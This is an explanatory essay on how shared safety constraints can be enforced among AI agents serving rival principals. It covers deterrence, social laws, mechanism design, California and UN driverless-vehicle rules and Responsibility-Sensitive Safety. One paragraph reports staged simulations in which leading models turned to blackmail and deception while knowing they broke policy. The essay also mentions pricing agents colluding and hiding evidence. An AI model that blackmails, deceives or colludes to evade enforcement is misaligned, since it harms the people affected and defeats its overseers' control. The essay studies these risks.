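# Enforcing shared safety constraints among AI agents that serve different principals

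## The problem and the ways to enforce a shared rule

An AI agent is software that chooses and takes actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. Examples include the driving system of a driverless van, a program that trades shares and an assistant that books restaurant tables. Agents of different principals increasingly work on the same roads, exchanges and websites, where one agent's actions can harm other agents and bystanders. A firm can set rules for its own agents and switch off any that break them, but nobody has that power over all the agents on a street when they belong to rival firms. A shared safety rule therefore needs someone to write it and a way to make agents follow it when their principals would profit from breaking it.

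Suppose two delivery firms each run one driverless van on the same narrow street. Each van can drive carefully or speed. Speeding delivers more parcels but makes the street more dangerous, and collisions and near misses delay both firms and cost them money. The daily profits are as follows.

| | Firm B drives carefully | Firm B speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A drives carefully | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
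| Firm A speeds | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Firm A's van can't determine in advance what B's van will do, but speeding earns A 1 more either way. If B drives carefully, A earns 4 by speeding instead of 3, and if B speeds, A earns 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both vans speed and each firm earns 2, when each could have earned 3 if both had driven carefully. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. The table also leaves out injuries to people on the pavement, which may never enter either firm's accounts.

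Neither van has malfunctioned. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a system acts according to the values and preferences of its principal, and both vans meet that standard. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the word in this sense and concludes that alignment is not enough, because capable, aligned agents can still produce disastrous outcomes together.

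A firm's own safeguards also do not protect it from the other firm. If Firm A fitted its van with a speed limiter, only B would be safer. If B went on speeding, the limiter would cut A's earnings from 2 to 1 and raise B's from 2 to 4. Better testing and stricter training have the same defect, because they change only the van of the firm that pays for them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) argues more generally that agents from different organisations should be expected to have different goals and beliefs, because the organisations do.

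### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Other kinds of problems can also arise between agents. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure based on the agents' goals and whether cooperation between the agents is desirable.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. Two vans trying to avoid a head-on crash will still crash if one keeps to its left and the other to its right. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The model is old now, but its weakness hardly explains the failures, since each copy had learned a workable convention and the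 two conventions conflicted.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean a failure between agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. They count any outcome where one party could be made better off without making another worse off. Two speeding vans qualify because they get 2 each when they could get 3 each.

Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have good reason not to want, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense. Adaptive pricing software spread through German petrol stations from 2017, and according to investigations that Hammond and colleagues cite, it raised margins in duopolies by 28%.

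How much enforcement a rule needs depends largely on which of these problems it addresses. Once everybody knows that traffic keeps right, no van gains by keeping left, so publishing the rule is mostly enough. Publishing a speed limit, by contrast, doesn't change the payoffs in the two firms' table. An enforcer looking for collusion has to find evidence, which the agents may be helping each other hide.

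### Prevention, deterrence and trained compliance

A shared constraint is a safety rule that applies to every agent in an environment, whoever its principal is, such as a street speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour. The rule-maker, such as a city council, decides what the constraint says. The enforcer checks actions against it and can refuse or penalise them. One body may do both jobs, as the host of a website (the party that runs the platform) often does. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), a document belongs to one principal, Alpha, and the rule forbids passing it to another, Beta, without approval or an authorised clean-up of its contents. The experiment made Beta's specialist agent the more attractive choice for the job, which gave the planning agent a reason to break the rule.

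Prevention means refusing a forbidden action before it takes effect. The enforcer therefore needs a checkpoint that the action must pass, such as a limiter that the city controls. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a software version for agents that share a user's calendars, files, payments and system settings. It checks each action just before the action leaves the agent, so the same check covers an agent that clicks on a screen and another vendor's agent that calls a programming interface. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further and requires a machine-checkable proof that a requested operation keeps to the agreed constraints before it runs.

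*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) considers agents that run heating and power in buildings for tenants, owners and grid operators. It proposes an independent checker between each decision and the device that carries it out, so that forbidden commands don't execute. But many safety rules concern a physical state, and blocking a command doesn't guarantee that state. For example, a limiter that refuses more power to a van's motor can't stop the van from gathering speed downhill. Ghoroghi therefore calls for a safe fallback for every refused command and monitoring after every permitted one. Another problem arises when agents share a safety margin, such as the spare capacity of a power line. Each permitted command uses up some of the margin, so checking requests one at a time gives agents a reason to rush to submit theirs first.

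Deterrence leaves the forbidden action possible and makes it a bad bargain. The standard analysis comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. For a firm that cares only about average profit, this yields a simple condition for deterrence:

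*p* × *F* > *g*

Here *p* is the chance of being penalised, *F* the size of the penalty and *g* the gain from breaking the rule.

On the street, *g* is 1 whatever the other van does. If the police catch one speeding trip in five, *p* is 0.2 and the penalty must exceed 5. With a penalty of 6, a lone speeder expects 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, which is less than the 3 it would earn by driving carefully. Against another speeder it expects 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 it would earn by driving carefully. Both vans therefore do best to drive carefully, so both firms earn 3 and nobody pays a fine. A penalty of 4 would fail at the same odds because it would cost a speeder only 0.8 on average, leaving a profit of 0.2 on each offence.

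A penalty above 5 is more than either firm can earn on its best day. If the law or a firm's bank balance caps the penalty at 4, the enforcer has to catch more than a quarter of the offences. Becker observed that catching offenders is expensive, while a fine costs society little because someone receives the money. In his model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few very heavily. But some offenders like risk, and they respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, which is how Becker read American crime data. Those who dislike risk respond more to the size. An agent that considered only its worst case would give up speeding at any fine above 1, however rarely the police caught anyone. Experiments with penalties are needed to find out which of these an AI agent resembles.

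The condition also assumes that the penalty falls on someone who cares about it. Ghoroghi notes that sanctions work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. There may also be no one to hold liable. Legal liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care, and Hammond and colleagues point out that perhaps neither the developer nor the user of an agent is liable if neither should have expected the harm. When several agents contribute to one accident, a court must also divide the blame.

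The remaining possibility is that the agent keeps the rule because its training or instructions incline it to. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles during training. Ghoroghi contrasts such training, which shapes one model's disposition, with a checkpoint, which determines what every agent may do regardless of its disposition. He sees the two as complements, which seems right, but relying on disposition has an obvious weakness on the street, because each firm writes its own van's instructions and earns more if it leaves out the speed limit.

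Instructions may also fail when a firm includes them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found that a ban on collusion that appeared only in the agents' prompts gave no reliable improvement in a simulated market. In a companion paper, *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training has similar limits. They cite simulations in which leading models turned to blackmail and deception while acknowledging that they were violating policy. These scenarios were staged, so they don't show how often models would do this in ordinary work. A more basic problem is that a rival firm usually can't inspect the other van's training, so it can't tell whether the van is disposed to follow the rule.

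### Social laws

Computer scientists studied how to design shared rules long before language models. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered a Stanford project to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single person could program them all, but without common rules the robots would have to negotiate at every encounter or swamp a central controller with requests. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that a designer restrict every robot's actions in advance, for example by requiring robots to keep right. Each programmer could then plan freely within the rules and count on the others to follow them.

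In the formal model of social laws, a constraint pairs an action with a condition under which no agent may take it. A social law is a set of these constraints, with at most one for each action. The designer also chooses some "focal" states that agents may need to travel between. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is certain to bring it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A law can fail this test because it is so loose that other agents can get in the way, or so strict that no permitted route remains. A ban on all movement, for example, would prevent every collision but also stop agents from reaching other focal states.

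They worked out the idea for robots on a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns. Their first law makes every robot follow one long snaking loop through all the squares without ever stopping. This prevents collisions even if the robots are blind, but a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach a nearby square, which can take thousands of steps on a 100 by 100 grid. The second law assumes that robots can see their immediate neighbours and that there are few robots compared with the size of the grid. It lays a coarser grid of one-way roads over the fine one, with first-come, first-served junctions and a fixed pattern of movement inside each block. This also prevents collisions, and a trip that takes *n* steps on an empty grid takes roughly 3*n* at worst. Better sensors thus allow a looser law, which gives each robot more room to plan.

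Finding a useful law is harder than using one. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed law is quick to check, but no known method finds one in every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of states. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a search for a law. The task in 3-SAT is to make every clause in a list true at once, where a typical clause is "x or y or not-z". Each clause becomes a step that the agent must take, and each term in the clause becomes an action that could move the agent forward. The action for x works only if the law forbids the action for not-x, so finding a law that lets the agent reach the end solves the puzzle. A designer needs to find the law only once, before the agents start, which makes the difficulty less of an obstacle. The problem also becomes tractable under some restrictions, for instance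 when an agent's state splits into a few nearly independent parts, such as position and arm angle, and only a few laws affect each part.

A useful law may still be stricter than necessary, so Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, looked for useful laws that impose as few constraints as possible and leave agents free to adapt when their goals or abilities change.

All these guarantees hold only if everyone obeys. In their conclusion, Shoham and Tennenholtz list "law-abiding citizenship" among the harder assumptions to relax and ask how vulnerable the society is to rogue agents. That assumption was fair for colleagues in one department. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that where each agent has a different designer, some laws would be irrational to follow. He defined a stable law, roughly, as one that neither agent gains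 by breaking while the other keeps it, assuming both judge each choice by its worst result. Such laws are hard to find in general, and sometimes none exists.

The two delivery firms show how this can happen. "Nobody speeds" is a useful law that guarantees each firm 3, but it is unstable because a van that breaks it alone earns 4. The only stable law in the table requires both vans to speed. A large enough fine would make "Nobody speeds" stable, but it requires an enforcer, which the 1995 theory did not include.

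### Consent, disclosure and compliance

Whether anyone can impose a constraint on agents without their cooperation depends on the kind of cooperation. It can mean consent (joining the system), disclosure (reporting truthfully to it), or compliance (obeying when disobedience is possible). An arrangement can do without one of these and still depend heavily on another.

Ways to enforce a shared rule on vans differ in how much they depend on consent, disclosure and compliance. A city doesn't need owners' consent because traffic law binds their vans anyway, but a private safety scheme that firms may join or ignore depends heavily on consent. A scheme that relies on the vans' own logs depends on disclosure, whereas a roadside radar measures speed directly. A speed limit sign depends entirely on compliance. A camera and a fine still depend on compliance but make it the profitable choice, and a limiter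 under the city's control removes most of the need for it. The limiter may still depend on disclosure if it sets the limit by the position the van reports.

The same test applies to software. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes controls in which every owner holds a copy of a common record and checks every action of every agent against it, so no owner has to trust another owner's agent to behave. But the owners must have joined the scheme, and the controls can't stop an action that is never submitted for checking.

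Economists have studied similar distinctions in mechanism design, the theory of rules that turn self-interested people's reports or bids into outcomes and payments. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written to accompany that year's economics prize, sets out the main results. Consent corresponds to the participation constraint, which requires that joining make nobody worse off. Disclosure corresponds to incentive compatibility, under which truthful reporting is each participant's best choice. Compliance corresponds to moral hazard, the problem of actions that nobody observes.

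The results show that an arrangement may have to give up one kind of voluntary cooperation to secure another. Suppose several firms consider buying a speed camera for their street. Each reports what the camera is worth to it, and they buy it if the reports add up to more than the cost. If they buy it, each firm pays the cost minus the total that the others reported. A firm's report can affect whether they buy the camera but not what the firm pays for it, so the firm has no reason to lie. But the payments generally don't add up to the price of the camera. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a scheme whose payments do add up, but it makes honesty each participant's best choice only on average, given what that participant expects of the others. Some participants would rather stay out of that scheme, so it works only if joining is compulsory.

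When joining is voluntary and the decision must be unanimous, larger groups are less likely to fund a common project. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 1990 result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite that the probability falls towards zero as the group grows, in one example even though everyone knows that all could gain. The Academy also notes that English villages enclosed their fields and drained their marshes much earlier than French ones, arguably because the French villages required everyone to agree.

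## Driverless cars under traffic law

Governments have gone further in making public rules for competing firms' agents on the roads than in almost any other area. A driverless car on a public street is subject to the same traffic law as other firms' driverless cars and human drivers.

Different bodies write the rules that apply to a driverless car. Road traffic law governs how anyone may drive, and in California it consists of the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances. Vehicle approval rules set the requirements a car must meet before a firm may sell it. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these rules. It had no safety rule specifically for automated driving as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An operating permit governs where and when a particular firm may run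 driverless cars, and in California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues it.

Because no federal rule covers the driving system, the state permit matters a great deal. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one, for 50,000 miles in each phase for a car or 500,000 for a heavy truck. Robotaxi companies also deal with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). After the DMV let Waymo, the state's largest robotaxi operator, expand, the company asked the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan (CPUC letter, 2026).

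### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum, WP.29, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two texts with the same technical foundation, Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

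Both texts centre on the safety case, a structured argument that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer makes claims (for example, that the car reliably detects pedestrians at night), explains why they should hold and supplies evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads. It must also define the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the system is designed. The benchmark for the system is a competent and careful human driver.

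A safety case can go out of date as soon as the software or the streets change. The manufacturer must therefore run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and handling hazards from development through the cars' time on the road. Auditors check this system periodically. The manufacturer must also monitor the cars in service, investigate dangerous events and report them to the authorities. Each car carries a recorder that stores safety data, protects it from tampering and lets investigators retrieve it in a standard format.

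The car must also obey traffic law and avoid collisions, but the texts contain almost no numerical requirements for this. A typical clause of the draft, quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety cases, management systems and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

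That choice makes the rules depend heavily on disclosure by the manufacturer, which argues that its own product is safe, selects much of the evidence and reports its own failures. Authorities can order audits and further tests, and the recorder gives them more reliable evidence than the company's word, but they will usually know much less about the software than its developers do.

The two texts belong to separate treaties that suit different ways of certifying a car. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Under that agreement, a public authority examines and approves each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. This regulation is a template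 that each country may copy into its own law, change or ignore.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior approval from an authority. Sidley, a law firm, thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. One obstacle may be that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to argue convincingly that a car is safe is neither. China, by contrast, has drafted a national regulation based on the UN text, with more detailed provisions added.

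### One violation in California

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was nobody to give it to (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*). A citation for a moving violation had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence, a DMV spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2026, *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*). A new state law, AB 1777, and the DMV's regulations under it made the manufacturer answerable instead, on the ground that only the manufacturer can correct the car's behaviour.

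If the same car makes the same turn after 1 July 2026, when the new procedure took effect, the officer can fill in a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The notice records the alleged violation, its date, time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the procedure, and its memo to the industry, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), describes it more briefly.

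If the officer stops the car, the officer leaves the notice where the car carries its registration and insurance papers or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The manufacturer has 72 hours from receiving the notice to submit it to the DMV. An officer who thinks the turn endangered people can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours. An officer who sees the violation but doesn't stop the car has 72 hours from the incident to send copies to the manufacturer and the DMV.

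The DMV reviews the incident and can demand more information from the manufacturer, including video and the system's steering and braking commands. It then decides what the manufacturer has to fix. If the manufacturer can't fix the problem, or the violations continue, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit.

Neither Article 3.8 nor the memo attaches a fine to the notice, although news reports called it a ticket. A company can instead lose its permit, even for submitting a notice late. This threat matters because, after a traffic stop, the DMV receives the notice from the company whose car broke the law. A company that withheld a notice would risk losing its permit if the officer told the DMV about the incident. Article 3.8 doesn't require the DMV to publish the notices it receives, so outsiders can't easily tell how many the police have issued since July.

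Parking offences do carry fines, and they suggest that California might not have missed much by leaving fines out. Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, worth $957,008, or about $115 each, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026). It got 4,178 in all of 2025 and almost as many in the first six and a half months of 2026. Its fleet was growing quickly, so the figures don't show that each car parked worse, but the fines didn't stop the practice. Phil Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Rodriguez that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He thinks the important thing is what the authorities do with the record.

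Since April 2026, the DMV's regulations have allowed it to cut the number of cars a company runs, limit where and when they drive and on which types of road, bar them from driving in certain weather, or require a test driver on board. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, and the company can ask for a hearing before the order takes effect. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can act at once. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. To get a restriction lifted, the company has to satisfy the DMV that it has dealt with the cause.

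Police also see only some of what happens. An analysis for the California Assembly quotes an assessment that reported cases of robotaxis stopping in traffic are probably a fraction of the total, because most reports concern late-night hours, when few people are around to notice. Article 3.8 now requires companies to report such stoppages every quarter, so regulators don't have to rely on chance observation. The DMV can suspend or revoke the permit of a company that submits misleading data.

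### One fault in thousands of cars

When a driverless car runs a red light, the violation is evidence about every car with the same software, whereas a human driver's violation is evidence about one person, and suspending that person's licence takes one bad driver off the road.

Suppose a software fault makes a car pass a stopped school bus once every 100,000 miles. A person who drove 12,000 miles a year and made the same mistake at the same rate would do it about once every eight years, and the police would probably never find out. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would do it four times a day. The danger to children is far greater, but the fault is much easier to detect, and one good update can remove it from the whole fleet.

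In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after video from Georgia showed one of its cars driving past a stationary school bus with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo replied that it had already updated its software to fix the problem. But on 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote that it had evidence of 19 incidents since the start of the school year, according to TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*. Had the cars been driven by 19 different people, each driver would have needed correcting separately. Since one company's software drove them all, it was reasonable to infer that the software still handled school buses badly, and in a different state from the one in the video.

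Fines for each offence are a weak incentive here. The company isn't choosing to pass buses, so its gain from the offence is the money it saves by postponing a repair. If the repair cost $1 million and each fine were $300, fines alone would make the repair worthwhile only if the company expected more than 3,333 of them. If police caught one violation in five, that would take over 16,000 violations. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation would presumably prompt a company to act sooner, but a penalty that grows with the size of the business is a more dependable incentive.

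The clearest example of such a penalty involves construction zones. In June 2026 Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall affecting up to 3,871 vehicles for the fault described in the title of the agency's letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The recall evidently didn't fix the problem, because three Waymo cars later entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280.

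The DMV barred Waymo from every California freeway from 11 November, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The agency cited an imminent hazard and "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo pointed out that the incident on Highway 101 had caused no collision or injury, but the DMV can act on a hazard before either occurs. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

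Waymo also stopped using freeways in the rest of the country. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California has no authority over Phoenix or Miami, but the cars there raise the same doubt, and a repeat of the problem in Arizona could have hurt Waymo's case with California regulators.

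The freeway ban depends on Waymo's compliance, because Waymo's own software keeps its cars off freeways and the DMV has no direct control over them. The ban is enforceable because other motorists would easily notice a breach and Waymo could lose the rest of its California business. That penalty would be a much weaker deterrent for a firm that was about to leave the state anyway. It would also deprive passengers of a service, which may make a regulator slow to use it.

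### Turning traffic law into code

Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 about driverless cars that interfere with police, ambulances and fire engines. California addresses this problem by letting local emergency officials draw a zone on a map and send it to the companies, which must direct their fleets to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Such a rule is easy to program because a computer can tell whether a car is inside the zone.

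Much of traffic law depends on judgement. California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent given the weather, visibility and traffic. A human driver makes a rough judgement, and a court can decide afterwards whether it was reasonable. A driving program has to turn "reasonable" into a specific speed in advance, and the right speed depends on how slippery the road is, how far the sensors can see through the rain and what people nearby might do. "A safe distance" raises the same problem, and engineers have proposed formal rules to define it.

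The company's engineers therefore write part of the rule. If the legislature requires a reasonable speed and Firm A's engineers interpret that as 40 kilometres an hour in heavy rain, then 40 is the rule for every car that A runs. Firm B's engineers may choose 50. B's cars then finish their trips sooner, and no officer can cite a numerical limit that they have exceeded. Firms are thus tempted to interpret the law generously, much as the two delivery firms were tempted to speed.

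One remedy is for a public body to break the law down into requirements it can test. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a Chinese method that divides driving into 12 core tasks and assesses them against 398 criteria, using simulation, closed test sites and real roads. Rival firms then face the same tests, and an outsider can check the results. But a car that meets all 398 criteria can still encounter a situation that the tests left out. A general duty of the UN kind covers such situations too, but it relies on the manufacturer's own argument about them. It seems best to use both, with tests for common situations and a safety case for the rest.

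Traffic law also changes, and it varies from town to town. California makes each manufacturer certify that it will update its cars by the date any change to the Vehicle Code or a relevant local ordinance takes effect. Otherwise, an out-of-date map or rule would put a whole fleet in breach at once.

### Breaking a rule for safety

A duty to obey traffic law can conflict with a duty to avoid collisions. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, a car may have to cross a solid line to get past. A car that never crossed the line would be stuck in the road, perhaps blocking an ambulance. Most human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and go round.

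Under California's Article 3.8, the manufacturer certifies that its system is designed to obey the Vehicle Code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the occupants or other road users. The difficulty is who decides what is necessary. A company could describe a manoeuvre that mainly saves time as one that avoids a rear-end collision, and its software would then repeat the manoeuvre across the fleet. Road users, like Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots, also plan on the assumption that others will keep to the rules. A child crossing in front of a school bus, for example, depends on cars stopping without exception.

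A total ban on exceptions would be easier to enforce, but it would sometimes require the more dangerous action. California's text allows a compromise. The exception applies to the manufacturer's certification of the design, but the section on notices has no matching exception, so an officer who sees a car cross the solid line can still issue a notice. The DMV can then ask for the sensor data and check whether there really was a tree. Because the notice carries no fine, a justified violation means little more than paperwork for the company, but a company whose cars repeatedly cross solid lines builds up a record that the DMV can act on.

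## What one car can guarantee when others break the rules

A manufacturer can program its own cars to keep a safe distance, but it cannot control how the car in front brakes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known attempt to work out what a car can guarantee despite this. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

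They wanted a proof because road testing would take too long. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show by testing alone that a driverless car was a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and repeat the test whenever it changed the planning software.

RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it can't see well and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. These rules have no legal force of their own, since manufacturers' duties come from traffic law and permits.

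### The safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane and neither reverses. The rear car needs a gap large enough to stop in if the front car brakes hard without warning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate this gap for the worst case within fixed limits on acceleration and braking. In that case, the front car brakes at the maximum rate the model allows, while the rear car accelerates as hard as the limits allow throughout its reaction time and then brakes only at the minimum rate it can be relied on to achieve.

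Let *u* be the rear car's speed, *w* the front car's speed, *t* the reaction time, *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration, *b* its minimum braking and *B* the front car's maximum braking. During the reaction time the rear car covers *ut* metres, plus another ½*at*² because it is accelerating. By then its speed is *u* + *at*. A car that brakes steadily at a rate *b* from a speed *s* stops after *s*²/2*b* metres, so the rear car needs a further (*u* + *at*)²/2*b*. The front car also moves forward before it stops, which gives the rear car *w*²/2*B* metres of extra room. The safe gap is therefore

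*ut* + ½*at*² + (*u* + *at*)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*

or zero if this comes out negative. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s², the terms are as follows.

| Part of the gap | Term | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during the reaction time at its original speed | *ut* | 10.0 |
| Extra travel because it is accelerating | ½*at*² | 0.4 |
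| Rear car's braking distance from 21.5 m/s | (*u* + *at*)²/2*b* | 57.8 |
| Less the front car's braking distance | *w*²/2*B* | −25.0 |
| Safe gap | | 43.2 |

The result is about 43 m, or a little over two seconds of driving. Comparing where the two cars stop is enough, because the front car brakes harder. Once the rear car is moving faster than the front car, it stays faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

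Suppose the front car hits a boulder and stops almost instantly. The last term disappears and the rear car needs 68 m. If it was keeping the 43 m that RSS requires, it will hit the front car at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly somebody else's car can stop. A company could drop the assumption and always leave 68 m, but its cars would then treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic couldn't flow normally.

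### Why no cars collide if all of them comply

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap between the cars is smaller than the safe gap, and both cars must then follow a "proper response". The rear car may take its full reaction time, but must then brake at its minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than the model's maximum.

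The proof works forward through time. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe, and no collision can happen while it stays safe. When the gap becomes dangerous, it has only just fallen below the safe gap, and the safe gap by definition leaves enough room for the proper response. That response ends with a safe gap or with the rear car standing still until the gap is safe. Either way, the same reasoning then applies to the next dangerous moment and every later one.

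Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also define a safe sideways gap. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. A car's response depends on which gap became unsafe last. It brakes if it has come up too close behind another car, and stops drifting if it has drifted too close to a car beside it.

In heavy traffic, a car calculates its response to each neighbour separately and follows the strictest one. This works because the responses never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, a car in the middle of a queue might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

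Cars on a road with parallel lanes therefore never collide if they all always follow the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the single-lane part of this result with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving machines.

RSS guarantees that cars won't collide only if every car complies. If the front car brakes harder than the maximum RSS assumes, the safe gap behind it is no longer sufficient. If a driver cuts in and keeps moving sideways, that driver has the duty to stop doing so, and the other car can fulfil its own basic duty and still be hit. RSS therefore also requires a car facing someone else's violation to brake or swerve if that would avoid the collision, provided it still fulfils its duties to everyone else. The car plans this manoeuvre assuming the offender will carry on as before, and sometimes no manoeuvre meets these conditions.

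### Never at fault and never hit

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that no car can guarantee that it will never be hit. Their example is a car in the middle lane of a motorway with other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. If the driver on the left swerves into it, the car has nowhere to go. A car can't avoid being boxed in like this unless it stays parked, because this happens on any busy road with several lanes.

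They therefore promise only that a car following RSS will never cause an accident. A car can meet this standard without consent or disclosure from the owners of other cars, because fault under RSS depends on the car's own response. Guaranteeing that nobody will crash would require all of them to comply. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits has good reason to value the weaker promise, but the passenger in the boxed-in car is hurt even if that car didn't cause the crash.

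The difference affects how fast a car may drive. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red signal while a car approaches on green. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is at a safe distance, the car must brake, even on green. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, RSS doesn't hold the car responsible. The car may therefore approach at normal speed. Human drivers do the same, and a car that slowed for everyone on the pavement would block the street, but allowing normal speed is a choice to accept some deaths for which the car is not to blame.

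RSS can also assign blame in odd ways. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that a vehicle may help other road users by departing from the proper response. A front car that brakes harder than the RSS maximum to avoid hitting a child has broken the rule that the car behind it relied on.

### Choosing the numbers

The front car's maximum braking is hard to know because better tyres or brakes can raise it, and the car behind can't see them. A car may not know its own minimum braking either, since this falls when its brakes are hot, wet or worn. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated the required gap at 25 m/s in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. It ranged from 1.4 m, for a car with excellent braking behind one with very poor braking, to 727 m, for a car on ice behind one on a good surface. Intel,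 which owned Mobileye, funded this research and employed Weast, so the criticism came from people who wanted RSS to work.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into narrow classes, such as a flat, dry motorway or an icy hill, and proving safety within each. A car would then keep long gaps only where it needed them. Uncertainty remains because the car still has to judge which class it is in, and it may not detect a patch of ice until its wheels reach it.

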